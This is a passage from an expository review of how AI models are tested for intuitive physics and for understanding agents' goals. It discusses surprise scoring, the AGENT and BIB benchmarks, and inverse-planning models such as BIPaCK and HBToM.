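Models that produce text can answer a question about the videos directly. Garrido and colleagues showed two such models pairs of videos, told them that exactly one video in each pair broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to choose 10–15% of the time, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. They could also read the probabilities that Qwen2-VL, the other model, assigned to its possible answers, which were often close to 50% for each video.

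To state an answer, a model must follow the instructions and put its judgement into words, so the answer also depends on how the researcher phrases the question. *IntPhys 2* used several prompts, some requiring a "yes" or "no" and others a digit. Even with the randomness setting at zero, models sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. The published figure for each model is from its best run, while the human figure is from a majority vote among three people.

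Human participants in AGENT rated their surprise from 0 to 100. Each person saw only one version of a trial, so Shu and colleagues put everyone's ratings on a common scale before comparing them. The average of ten people's ratings ordered every pair correctly, while a single person's ratings ordered about 91% of pairs correctly. Whether a model looks better or worse than people can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one person or with the average of a group.

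### From scores to accuracy

Whatever the surprise score, AGENT converts it into pairwise accuracy with one formula. Take a set of videos that share the same familiarization, with N₊ surprising videos and N₋ expected ones. Write r⁺ for the score of a surprising video and r⁻ for the score of an expected one. Then

accuracy = 1/(N₊N₋) × (number of pairs in which r⁺ > r⁻)

If two surprising videos score 5 and 2, and two expected ones score 1 and 3, the surprising video scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the accuracy is 75%. With one video of each kind, there is only one pair, so the accuracy is either 0% or 100%. A tie counts as wrong, though ties are rare with decimal scores.

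The formula discards the size of the difference, so a surprising video that scores 3.001 against 3 counts as much as one that scores 30 against 3. Error units mean different things in different models, but orderings can be compared across all of them. However, high accuracy doesn't imply strong surprise. In Garrido and colleagues' tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden, V-JEPA ordered nearly all pairs correctly, even though the impossible video's score was only 0.008 higher on average, on a base of about 0.56.

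### The maximum and the mean

Most of these measures give a number for each step, and the formula needs one for each video. Researchers usually take the maximum or the mean, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model makes these errors on a pair of four-step videos:

| | Step errors | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected video | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected video | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

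The model fails if surprise is scored by the maximum, because its score is higher for the expected video, but it passes if surprise is scored by the mean. The maximum can detect a violation that lasts only a moment, such as the frame in which the agent turns the wrong way, but a single frame that is hard to predict can also decide the result. The mean is less affected by one such frame, but it may hide a brief violation in a long video.

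Gandhi and colleagues chose the maximum for their BIB baselines because the alternatives, including the mean, consistently gave lower scores. Hein and Diepold's transformer did better with the mean on most tasks, so they reported both. The choice of rule matters most for the task in which an agent uses a key to remove a barrier. The transformer got 92.6% of those pairs right by the mean and 84.7% by the maximum, while the best earlier neural network scored 79.9% by the maximum. The transformer's lead over that network is therefore almost 13 points if the transformer is scored by the mean, but about 5 if both are scored by the maximum.

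Choosing a scoring rule in advance is hard with BIB because its training videos contain only expected outcomes. Researchers therefore cannot use them to test which rule best separates expected from unexpected outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead set the weights of their combined score using a separate synthetic dataset.

Garrido and colleagues found that the better rule also depends on the task. The mean worked better for comparing the two videos in a pair, and the maximum for judging videos one at a time. A single video's mean depends largely on how complicated the scene is. In the hidden-object tests, the average mean was about 0.56 for possible videos and 0.57 for impossible ones, and videos within each group varied by more than that difference. The average maximum was about 0.58 for possible videos and 0.61 for impossible ones.

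Researchers also tune how many past frames the model can use. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* followed earlier work and reported each condition's accuracy at whichever number of frames scored highest. Choosing the best of several results raises the score even if the model has learned nothing. On its main set of 506 pairs, *IntPhys 2* ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. If 12 models guessed at random on that many pairs, the best score would average between 53% and 54%. Real runs of one model resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller, but it matters when many published scores are only a few points above 50%. *IntPhys 2* also has a held-out set on which each model ran only once.

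### Scores far below 50%

BIB has 1,000 pairs per task, so a model that guessed at random would almost always score between 47% and 53%. The baseline that had learned the agent's usual location instead of its preferred object got 26.3% of the preference pairs right. Reversing all its answers would have given nearly 74%, so its surprise scores carried a good deal of information about which video in each pair was the unexpected one.

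A very low pairwise accuracy shows that a model errs consistently, but the cause may not be a mistaken belief about agents. Hein and Diepold's transformer scored only 29.5% on pairs in which two agents take the same kind of needless detour. One agent had moved efficiently during familiarization and the other had not, so the detour should be more surprising from the efficient one. The transformer's average surprise was almost the same for both, and its activations suggested that it treated the two agents alike. Hein and Diepold attribute the small remaining difference to training, which included no inefficient agents and so probably left the model less certain about them. Because pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference, this slight uncertainty looks like a strong expectation.

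### Pairs with no expectation

In the detour task, BIB labels the inefficient agent's detour "no expectation" rather than "expected", because an observer has little reason to predict how that agent will move. The BIB tasks with a new agent or a blocked object also include "no expectation" outcomes.

A choice can be somewhat surprising even when the observer has no expectation about it. An observer who knows that an agent prefers red might give red a probability of 0.95 and blue 0.05, but should give each 0.5 for a new agent. Under the log-probability score, the new agent's choice of blue gets 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the familiar agent's choice of red and 3.0 for its choice of blue. As usual, the model passes if the familiar agent's choice of blue gets a higher surprise score than the new agent's.

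This comparison doesn't test whether the model has no expectation about the new agent, because a model that confidently expected the new agent to choose blue would also pass. A model with the right view of both agents could fail if an unfamiliar shape on the screen raised its prediction error. Using all four outcomes would reduce both problems. The difference in surprise between blue and red should be large for the familiar agent and close to zero for the new one.

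Li and colleagues face the same difficulty in a task about imitation, where an agent copies the movements of another agent it had approached earlier. In one version, the movement could also be an efficient way to reach an object, so it is less clearly imitation. The outcome is then only "less expected", but they treat it as unexpected to keep the task format consistent. A model's accuracy on these pairs therefore shows how it ranks two plausible events, not whether it detects a violation.

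### Difficult images

Prediction error rises when an agent does something odd, but also when the picture is hard to predict. When Gandhi and colleagues rendered the BIB tasks in three dimensions and trained their video model on those versions, its accuracy on one test of efficient movement fell from 99.2% to 66.3%. The agents behaved as before, and the researchers think the model had more trouble predicting movement in depth.

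Pairing videos controls for much of this, because anything the two videos share affects both scores. *IntPhys 2* recommends pairs for this reason. It also includes repeated recordings of some scenes that differ only in details such as drifting clouds, to show how much trivial changes affect the score. Agent videos are harder to match because the two outcomes usually show different paths, and sometimes different barriers or agents, so one may be harder for the model to draw regardless of the agent's goal. BIB controls for one such difference with a version of the efficiency task in which the efficient and inefficient paths take the same time.

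Another control is to change the image without breaking the rule under test. *LeWorldModel* (2026) used this control in three simulated physical environments, with a model that predicts learned features. In some videos an object suddenly changed colour, and in others one or more objects jumped to a random place. The jumps consistently raised the model's surprise above its level for the unaltered video. The colour change lets researchers check how much of that rise any sudden change would produce.

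Garrido and colleagues also scored 20 untrained networks, which got about 58% on one set of videos about whether objects stay up when supported. Something in the images made the right answer easier to pick, so a trained model's score on that set shows learning only if it beats that figure, not just the 50% expected by chance.

### Where the surprise arises

A whole-video score can be right for the wrong reason if the extra error comes from a part of the picture unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested for this with V-JEPA models and physics videos. They marked the first frame in which the relevant object differed between the possible and impossible videos. In each later frame, they marked the area where the object's outline differed between the two. They could then compare the usual score, averaged over the whole picture, with a score from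 only the marked areas.

For one model, partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children, the two scores gave these results on 150 pairs:

| | Marked-area score correct | Marked-area score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole-picture score correct** | 47 | 19 |
| **Whole-picture score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of the 66 pairs that the model passed by the usual score, it was no more surprised where the violation took place. It failed another 24 pairs by the usual score because errors elsewhere outweighed its greater surprise at the violation. Both scores were below 50% overall, so some of the disagreement may be noise from a weak model. The choice of score also affected stronger models, but not always in the same direction. On videos about continuous motion, one model's score fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only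 the marked areas, while another's rose from about 68% to 73%.

Agreement between the two scores is not evidence of understanding either. It was about 89% before training, fell to about 59% during training and returned to about 89% by the end, when accuracy was still near 50%. Measuring error only in the marked area also doesn't remove the problem of difficult images. In one example, three models had more error in that area for the possible video, perhaps because it contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one.

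Xu and Cai did not test agent videos, where the violation is harder to mark because no single part of the picture is wrong. The agent's choice of object is unexpected only because of what the agent did before. Researchers could still mark the moment when the expected and unexpected paths separate and check whether the model's surprise rises then.

Hein and Diepold's analysis of the key-and-barrier task suggests this would be worth doing. Most of their transformer's error on the expected videos came from the agent's first and last steps. The model often predicted that the key would vanish at the first step and that the barrier would disappear near the end, even though the agent had not used the key. In the training videos, the key was always beside the agent, and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal. The transformer passed more than 90% of these pairs when scored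 by the mean, although it had apparently learned when the key and barrier usually disappear instead of what makes them disappear.

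## Inferring goals and constraints by inverse planning

Hein and Diepold's transformer apparently did not infer the causes of agents' movements. An observer that did would need a way to infer an agent's goal and constraints from its movements. The most developed theory of how to do this is inverse planning, in which the observer assumes that the agent plans its actions and works out which goals would have led a planner to act as the agent did.

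### Running a planner backwards

Planning goes from goals to actions. In the version that Liu and colleagues apply to infants, an agent gains a reward R from reaching a state S and pays a cost C for an action A. It picks the action with the highest utility U:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

The observer sees the action but not the reward or the cost, and can work back to them with Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

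The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, or how plausible those rewards and costs were before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, or the chance that an agent with those rewards and costs would act this way. The observer finds the likelihood by working out how such an agent would plan.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the same rule for a single goal and include the setting:

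P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The observer predicts the agent's next move by working out what the agent would do under each possible goal, then averaging those predictions, weighted by the probability of each goal. If a wall disappears between familiarization and test, the probabilities of the goals stay the same and only the plans change, so the observer can expect a path it has never seen.

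Real agents wobble and make mistakes, so a theory that ruled out every inefficient step would soon fail. Baker and colleagues instead make better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β is an efficiency parameter. At zero the agent acts at random, and as β rises it takes the best action more reliably.

Inferring goals and constraints from behaviour is harder than planning because different combinations of goals, costs and efficiency can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward and cost while halving β changes none of the predictions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer would have to see everything relevant and be free to design new environments,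 and the agent would have to maximise utility perfectly in every environment. A violation-of-expectation test shows only a few fixed videos, so the observer must rely on prior assumptions and usually gets probabilities rather than a definite answer.

### Eight choices of the same object

Suppose an agent can reach object A or object B with equal effort and chooses A in all eight familiarization trials. The observer begins with no idea how strongly this agent favours A, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the agent's probability of choosing A. After n choices of A and none of B, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent will choose A next:

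P(A next) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

The probability that the agent chooses A next is 1/2 before familiarization, 2/3 after one choice of A and 9/10 after eight. Surprise, the negative natural log of the probability, is then 0.11 nats for a ninth choice of A and 2.30 nats for a switch to B.

| Test trial | Probability of choosing A | Probability of choosing B | Surprise if the agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
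| Same agent, both objects within reach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| New agent, both objects within reach | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Same agent, walls enclose A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the objects' places doesn't change the probabilities in the table, because the observer assigned them to the objects, not to their locations. For a new agent, both probabilities return to 1/2, since the eight choices were evidence only about the first agent. When walls enclose A, the first agent's preference is unchanged, but B is the only goal it can reach.

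The exact figures depend on the prior. AGENT's preference trials show only one familiarization video, which would raise A's probability to 2/3. An observer who assumed that most agents almost always pick the same object could reach 0.92 after a single choice. Both would rank the two outcomes correctly, so pairwise accuracy would not distinguish the two observers.

### A detour behind a screen

The same reasoning can reveal a constraint. Suppose the agent is heading for A, and the direct route costs 4 units of effort and a detour costs 8. With no wall in the way and an efficiency parameter of 1, the probability of the detour is

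e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) = 0.018

If the observer can see that there is no wall, the surprise is about 4 nats for the detour and about 0.02 for the direct route. Infants showed the same pattern when the small circle jumped over empty space.

Now suppose a screen hides the direct route, and the observer thinks a wall behind it is as likely as not. A wall would force the agent to take the detour, so the detour has a probability of 1 if there is a wall and 0.018 if there isn't. After seeing the detour, the observer's probability for the wall is

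(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.018) ≈ 0.98

When the screen drops, a wall is hardly surprising (about 0.02 nats), while an empty space is much more surprising (about 4.0 nats). The observer has predicted the wall from the agent's movement alone.

The strength of that prediction depends on how efficient the observer takes the agent to be:

| Efficiency parameter | Probability of the detour with no wall | Probability of a wall after seeing the detour |
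|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

A detour is weak evidence of a wall even if the agent chooses at random, because such an agent would take the direct route half the time if there were no wall. The inference also depends on how likely the observer thought a wall was before seeing the detour. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, an efficient agent's detour raises it to about 0.86.

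Robotics researchers have studied the same problem for machines that learn from demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes the task is known and infers the constraints that make the demonstrated behaviour most probable. In the example, adding a wall makes the detour about 56 times more likely. But likelihood alone would favour a world in which walls blocked every route the agent didn't take, so an observer also needs some reason to prefer fewer constraints.

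### What an agent will pay

In the scenes that Liu and colleagues showed to ten-month-olds, the agent reached each target equally often, so counting choices does not help. The observer has to consider how much effort each success took and how much each refused action would have taken.

Suppose that crossing a low, medium or high obstacle has a cost of 2, 4 or 8, and that staying put has no cost or reward. An agent that maximises utility acts only if the reward exceeds the cost. If it crosses the medium obstacle to reach A but refuses the high one, A's reward must lie between 4 and 8. If it crosses the low obstacle to reach B but refuses the medium one, B's reward must lie between 2 and 4. A's reward must therefore be higher, so the agent should choose A when the cost of reaching each is the same.

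These bounds are strict only for a perfect planner. If B's reward were 3 and β were 1, the agent would still cross the medium obstacle to reach B about 27% of the time. A single refusal therefore makes a low reward more likely but doesn't prove it, and an observer using Bayes' rule would become more confident with each consistent choice.

### How well the theory fits people

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe applied an early version of the theory to a simplified form of the jumping-circle experiment. When an obstacle explained the curved path during training, their model assigned a much higher probability to the straight test path than to the curved one. Without such an obstacle in training, it assigned the two about equal probability, and infants apparently also found them about equally likely.

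The second result comes from including goals such as "reach the large circle by way of this point" in the model. Baker and colleagues gave these complex goals a low prior probability, but a needless detour makes them more probable. In another simulation, after three curved paths with no obstacle to explain them, the model predicted a curved path at test. Similarly, the infants who saw a rectangle squeeze through a narrow gap for no reason, and then looked longer when it took the easy detour, may have inferred that going through the gap was part of its goal. The theory can accommodate both equal looking and a reversal, but which one it predicts depends on the amount of evidence and on how strongly the prior favours simple goals. To test the theory, researchers would have to fix that prior before seeing the result.

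Adults can give more detailed judgements than infants. In the same paper, sixteen adults watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from different starting places. In one condition it took more or less direct routes, and in the other it always passed through the same unmarked spot first. After each run, people judged which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place. Those who saw the indirect runs at first expected a direct path, but with every run they grew more confident that the mouse would go through the spot. The model's predictions changed in the same gradual way.

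In the 2009 study, Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with a simpler rule that the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. Sixteen participants watched circles move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. In one comparison, the agent went around a wall on its way to a goal in the lower corner. When the wall had a gap that offered a quicker route, participants rated that goal less likely while the agent was still going around. Their ratings therefore took into account a route the agent did not use. The model that best fitted the ratings used inverse planning and allowed the agent's goal to change along the way.

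However, the participants knew from the instructions that the circles were intelligent aliens, that each was heading for a goal, and that aliens couldn't pass through walls. The screen also marked the possible goals. The results are good evidence that adults weigh goals roughly as the theory describes when they are given the possible goals, but the participants didn't have to come up with those goals themselves.

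### BIPaCK: simulating paths in a physical scene

Shu and colleagues built Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge (BIPaCK) for AGENT's three-dimensional scenes. The model first uses the position, size, type and colour of everything in the opening frame to build a rough copy of the scene in a physics simulator. Obstacles become boxes, and the agent and objects become spheres.

It then tries out different values for the unknown quantities. Some concern physics, such as gravity, friction and density. Others concern the agent, namely the reward it gets from each object and how heavily force counts as a cost. For each set of values, a planning program searches for the path with the greatest net reward:

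predicted path = the path that maximises (reward of the object reached − sum of the costs of all steps)

BIPaCK judges each set of values by how close the predicted path comes to the path the agent actually took:

P(observed path | values) = exp(−0.2 × distance between the two paths)

For instance, predicted paths at distances of 1 and 10 give likelihoods of about 0.82 and 0.14, so the first set of values receives about six times as much support from that video. BIPaCK calibrates the values on the training videos and adjusts them for each agent using the familiarization videos. The surprise score for the test trial is the average distance between the predicted and observed paths:

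surprise = E[distance(observed test path, predicted test path)]

The letter E stands for an average over all the sets of values, weighted by their current probabilities.

Because the scoring uses distance instead of probability, going to the wrong object on the far side of the scene produces a large error, while a needless hop near the direct path produces a small one, even if both are equally implausible. The planner also needs accurate cost estimates. Shu and colleagues report that in trials with an unusually small obstacle, BIPaCK sometimes estimated the costs inaccurately and predicted that the agent would walk around a wall it actually jumped over.

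### HBToM: learning what each agent is like

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model for BIB, a hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind (HBToM), puts more emphasis on differences between agents. It is hierarchical because it starts with general assumptions about what agents are like and uses them to learn each agent's own preferences and efficiency.

The model represents an agent's preferences as a list of probabilities, one for each object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with the same flat prior as the example above, so eight choices of A bring its probability to 9/10. At the start of a trial, the model draws a goal from this list. If walls enclose an object, a step called FEASIBILIZE removes it from the list and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so choosing B is unsurprising when A is out of reach.

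The model then plans a route on a grid. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, and a search program finds the cheapest way to the goal from every square the agent visits and from the neighbouring squares. The agent chooses its action a in situation s according to

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

where Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available. HBToM considers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent repeatedly takes needless detours during familiarization, the lower values become more probable. In the simple two-route example, one needless detour is about eight times as likely at β = 0.2 as at β = 0.8. After several of them, another detour at test should come as little surprise.

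HBToM combines three measures of surprise, each taken at its highest point during the test trial:

- the change in its beliefs about the agent's current goal
- the change in its beliefs about the agent's efficiency
- how improbable the latest observation was, compared with the first observation of the trial

The first two measures use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. In the running example, the model begins the test trial with probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the agent clearly heads for B, these become 0 and 1, a change of 0.9. If it heads for A, the change is 0.1. A new agent produces a change of 0.5 whichever object it chooses, and an agent with only one reachable object produces no change.

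A logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts each measure into a plausibility rating that falls as surprise rises. With the weights that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list for the first measure, changes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratings of about 0.99, 0.51 and 0.01. The model multiplies the three ratings:

plausibility = goal rating × efficiency rating × observation rating

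A low rating on any one measure therefore makes the whole trial implausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected that no single measure would be enough. For example, the efficiency measure misses an agent that changes its goal but still moves efficiently. The researchers had not yet tested the measures separately. They set the third measure's weight by hand and tuned the others on 220 artificial episodes.

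### What the designers supplied

BIPaCK orders about 96% of AGENT's pairs correctly, and HBToM scores about 95% or higher on each BIB task. Some of this success may come from knowledge the designers built in. In the main experiments, Shu and colleagues gave BIPaCK the true position and identity of everything in the scene. They also gave it a physics simulator and the assumption that agents' goals are objects. HBToM read agents' identities and positions from data files, and its programmers wrote out the rules of the grid world, including what a key does. Hein and Diepold's transformer failed to learn what a key does from video.

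The benchmarks also suit these models unusually well. To generate AGENT's videos, Shu and colleagues assigned each agent preferences and sent it along a path designed to overcome the obstacles, so a model that assumes stable preferences and efficient movement matches how the videos were made. Those assumptions fit everyday life less well, because people have habits, change their minds and want things other than objects.

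Shu and colleagues reply that built-in knowledge helps a model generalise. BIPaCK's accuracy hardly changed when they left whole types of trial out of its training, while their neural network's fell considerably. BIPaCK also still had to learn, because its simulator differed from the one that produced the videos and it had to estimate the forces and costs itself. They conclude that a model must acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan to pass at human levels. Their comparison shows that this knowledge is enough and that their neural network did not acquire it from AGENT's videos, but comparing two models doesn't show that a model could pass in no other way.

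Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that models like theirs are interpretable. If HBToM rates a trial as implausible, a researcher can check whether its estimate of the agent's goal or of the agent's efficiency changed. This is an advantage, but it exists because the programmers decided what each quantity would represent. A neural network with the same score might represent preferences in a similar way or use a shortcut, and researchers could not tell which from the score.

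Both groups acknowledge that designing a planner and a model of the environment takes work, and more of it as scenes and goals become more realistic. Shu and colleagues note that BIPaCK needs an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction, which may not be available outside a simulation. Perception seems the easier part to replace, at least in simple scenes. A variant of HBToM that inferred the state of the grid from three-dimensional images performed about as well as the original on DARPA's version of BIB. The assumption about which kinds of goals are possible is harder to remove, because Bayes' rule only assigns probabilities to hypotheses that someone or something has proposed.

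### What the agent can see and know

BIPaCK and HBToM assume that agents know everything relevant about the scene. Baker and colleagues describe this assumption as a special case of a more general theory in which beliefs depend on what an agent can see. It makes both models compatible with Csibra and Gergely's teleological stance, since neither has to represent an agent's beliefs separately from the facts.

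In *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference of Preference, Knowledge, and Perceptual Access*, Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption. Their model, POPKI, infers what an agent sees and which objects it knows about, as well as what it prefers. They tested it on new AGENT-style trials based on a 2007 infant study by Luo and Baillargeon. In some trials, the agent could see both objects throughout familiarization. In others, a barrier hid one object from the agent. In a third type, both objects were visible until barriers dropped into place. At test, the agent could always see both objects.

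In the running example, suppose a barrier hides B from the agent during all eight trips to A, and the observer thinks it equally likely that the agent does or doesn't know B is there. An agent unaware of B would go to A every time, whatever it preferred. The trips therefore lower the probability that the agent knows about B from 1/2 to 1/10, and they are only weak evidence of its preference. Once both objects are in view, the probability that the agent chooses A is only 0.54, so a choice of B has a surprise of 0.78 nats instead of 2.30. If the agent had seen B before the barrier dropped, the surprise would be the full 2.30 nats.

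POPKI keeps many combinations of hypotheses, simulates the path an agent would take under each, and gives more weight to those whose paths match the video. Chen and colleagues measured how much more surprising one video in each pair was than the other, not only which was more surprising. They had 84 people rate 24 pairs. The difference in people's ratings was smallest when the agent had not seen one of the objects, and POPKI showed the same pattern. Across the pairs, POPKI's differences correlated with people's at 0.85, compared with 0.38 for ToMnet-G, the neural network that Shu and colleagues had tested on AGENT. ToMnet-G also rated the expected video as more surprising in 41.7% of pairs.

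The correlation of 0.85 is less detailed evidence than it appears. Chen and colleagues standardised POPKI's scores within pairs, which made the difference between the two videos' scores nearly the same, about 2.0, for every pair in which the agent knew about both objects. The correlation therefore largely reflects POPKI's success in separating those pairs from the ones with a hidden object. Even so, pairwise accuracy would not have shown this distinction, because the surprising video can rank higher in both kinds of trial.

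### Language and vision models as components

Since 2024, researchers have tried to replace some of the hand-built parts of inverse planning with pretrained models. The parts they replace vary a good deal.

One use of vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, is to read the scene. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) presents LIRAS, in which such a model identifies the object in each square of a grid and writes a symbolic description of the grid. The system then finds the action that best explains each change and runs inverse planning on the result. The costs that make a detour unlikely still come from a planning program.

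Another approach has a language model estimate how likely an action is under each goal, which removes the need for a separate planner. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) sums the logarithms of such estimates over a sequence of actions and chooses the hypothesis with the highest total. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, extend the idea to two people in a simulated home, using video and text. In one scene, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If she was trying to hinder him, she must have believed it was somewhere else. Their system, LIMP, answered such questions significantly better than the large multimodal models they tested, which had to answer directly.

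LIMP describes goals and beliefs in ordinary language, whereas an earlier system, BIP-ALM, needed hand-designed symbols. But *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that both still assume household settings and goals about where objects are. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) addresses the limited choice of goals by expressing each goal as a short program, which can include an order of steps or a spatial requirement. It tests these programs by running a robot planner in reverse.

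*AutoToM* (2025) relies most on a language model, which proposes the possible values of each hidden quantity and estimates every probability that Bayes' rule needs. The system chooses which quantities to consider for each question. This makes it far more flexible than HBToM, but the language model's estimates may not come from weighing costs and rewards. In the detour example, 0.018 followed from the lengths of the two routes. A language model might give a similar figure because it has compared the routes, or because people in its training text usually walk straight to what they want. The system would apply Bayes' rule correctly to either estimate, so a correct answer would not show whether the language model represents agents as planners.

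## The AGENT benchmark

Shu and colleagues designed AGENT to test whether a model that correctly predicts agents' behaviour does so by weighing goals against costs or by some easier method. When they released it in 2021, they tested BIPaCK, which plans in a simulated copy of the scene, and ToMnet-G, a neural network. ToMnet-G did nearly as well as BIPaCK on the kinds of trial it had trained on, but much worse on new kinds.

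AGENT stands for "Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint, uTility". The animations come from ThreeDWorld, a program that simulates physics and draws three-dimensional scenes. Each animation shows a single agent, one or two objects it might want, and often something in its way. The objects have seven shapes, and the agent may have to deal with a wall, a door, a ramp, a platform, a chasm or a bridge.

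Each trial consists of a familiarization phase and one test video. Of the 3,360 trials, 1,920 are for training, 480 are for checking a model during development, and 960 are for the final test, grouped into 480 pairs. Only the final test contains surprising outcomes, so a model can't learn from examples what a surprising video looks like.

IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) gives the number of videos in AGENT as 8,400, while Shu and colleagues' poster for the same conference gives 9,240. Both are probably right. Trials about cost-reward trade-offs have four familiarization videos and the others have one, and the two trials in a test pair share their familiarization videos. If the four scenarios are equal in size, there are 8,400 different videos, or 9,240 when the shared ones are counted twice.

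### Thirteen trial types

AGENT has four scenarios, which Shu and colleagues divide into 13 trial types. The types within a scenario test the same expectation, but a shortcut that works on one type often fails on another.

The goal-preference scenario follows Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball. The agent stands between two objects and goes to one of them. In type 1.1, the two objects are equally hard to reach, both in familiarization and at test. Type 1.2 has the same kind of familiarization, but the preferred object is easier to reach at test. Types 1.3 and 1.4 repeat these two test settings after a familiarization in which the agent overcame a harder obstacle to get the object it preferred.

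An observer who assumes that agents take whatever is easier to reach will get types 1.2 and 1.4 right without remembering anything about familiarization. The assumption doesn't help with types 1.1 and 1.3, but an observer who guessed on those would still average 75% on goal preferences if the four types were equally common.

The action-efficiency scenario extends the experiment with the jumping circle. An agent takes an efficient path past an obstacle to an object, the setting changes, and in the surprising video the agent still takes the old path. In type 2.1, the obstacle is gone. In type 2.2, it is still there but out of the way, so an observer can't rely on the rule that agents jump whenever they are near an obstacle. Type 2.3 has a smaller obstacle, and type 2.4 has a different kind, such as a wall with a door.

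In all four of these types, the expected path is the more direct one, so an observer could get them right by always predicting a nearly straight path and ignoring obstacles. Type 2.5 rules this out by putting a solid wall across the path from familiarization. The agent passes through the wall in the surprising video and avoids it in the expected one.

The scenario with unobserved constraints adapts the study in which a ball jumped behind a screen. A screen hides the middle of the agent's curved path, and the test then shows what was behind it. In type 3.1, the expected video reveals an obstacle and the surprising video reveals none. An observer could pass by learning to associate curved paths with obstacles. In type 3.2, the surprising video also reveals an obstacle, but one the agent could have passed with less effort, so the observer has to consider whether that particular obstacle made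 the path worthwhile.

The last scenario, cost-reward trade-offs, comes from research on how much effort an agent will make to reach each of two objects. Four familiarization videos show which obstacles the agent overcomes for each object and which ones make it give up. At test, the objects are equally hard to reach in type 4.1, and the preferred one is easier to reach in type 4.2.

| Shortcut | Types on which it works | Types on which it fails |
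|---|---|---|
| Agents take the object that is cheaper to reach | 1.2, 1.4, 4.2 | 1.1, 1.3, 4.1 (it makes no prediction) |
| Agents repeat their earlier path | None of the efficiency types | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Agents take the most direct path, whatever is in the way | 2.1 to 2.4 | 2.5 |
| A curved path means there is an obstacle | 3.1 | 3.2 (it fits both videos) |

As in the infant study, an observer could still use a shortcut to pass type 4.1 by associating the preferred object with larger obstacles. AGENT has no trial type that would detect this.

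### How people rated the videos

Shu and colleagues checked that people find the "surprising" videos surprising by having 300 participants rate 240 of the test trials, a quarter of the total. Each trial received ten ratings, so each person rated about eight trials. The average ratings matched the labels on every pair.

A single observer's accuracy of 91% is harder to interpret. Nobody rated both versions of a trial, so the figure compares one person's rating of the surprising video with another person's rating of the expected one. Rescaling the ratings removes only part of the difference in how two people use the scale. Someone who watched both videos might well order them correctly more than 91% of the time. A model has an advantage in this comparison because it scores both videos itself.

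### The planner and the network

ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet that represents each scene as a graph, in which the agent and the other things in the scene are points and lines connect the agent to everything else. One part of the network turns the graph for each moment into a list of numbers. Another part processes these lists in sequence to summarise the agent's behaviour in each familiarization video, and the network then pools the summaries.

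For the test trial, ToMnet-G receives this pooled summary and the initial state of the new scene. It predicts a small movement, shifts the agent by that amount, and predicts the next movement from the new position. Repeating this produces the complete path needed to compute its surprise score.

Shu and colleagues first trained both models on every trial type. They then left out one type at a time and tested the models on the missing type, and finally did the same with whole scenarios. Their main results, as pairwise accuracy, were:

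| Missing from training | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 90% |
| The trial type used in the test | 94% | 65% |
| The scenario used in the test | 94% | 71% |

ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a single person when nothing was left out of its training. The other two rows make it unlikely that the network had learned how agents choose and plan, because a model that understood walls, costs and preferences in general should not need examples of each particular way of combining them. BIPaCK, which has a built-in planner and simulator, hardly needed such examples.

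These results cover two models from 2021, one of them a fairly small network trained on fewer than 2,000 trials, so they do not show how a later network with much more training would perform on the same videos. The method is still useful, because the first row alone would have given a misleading picture of ToMnet-G.

### What the averages hide

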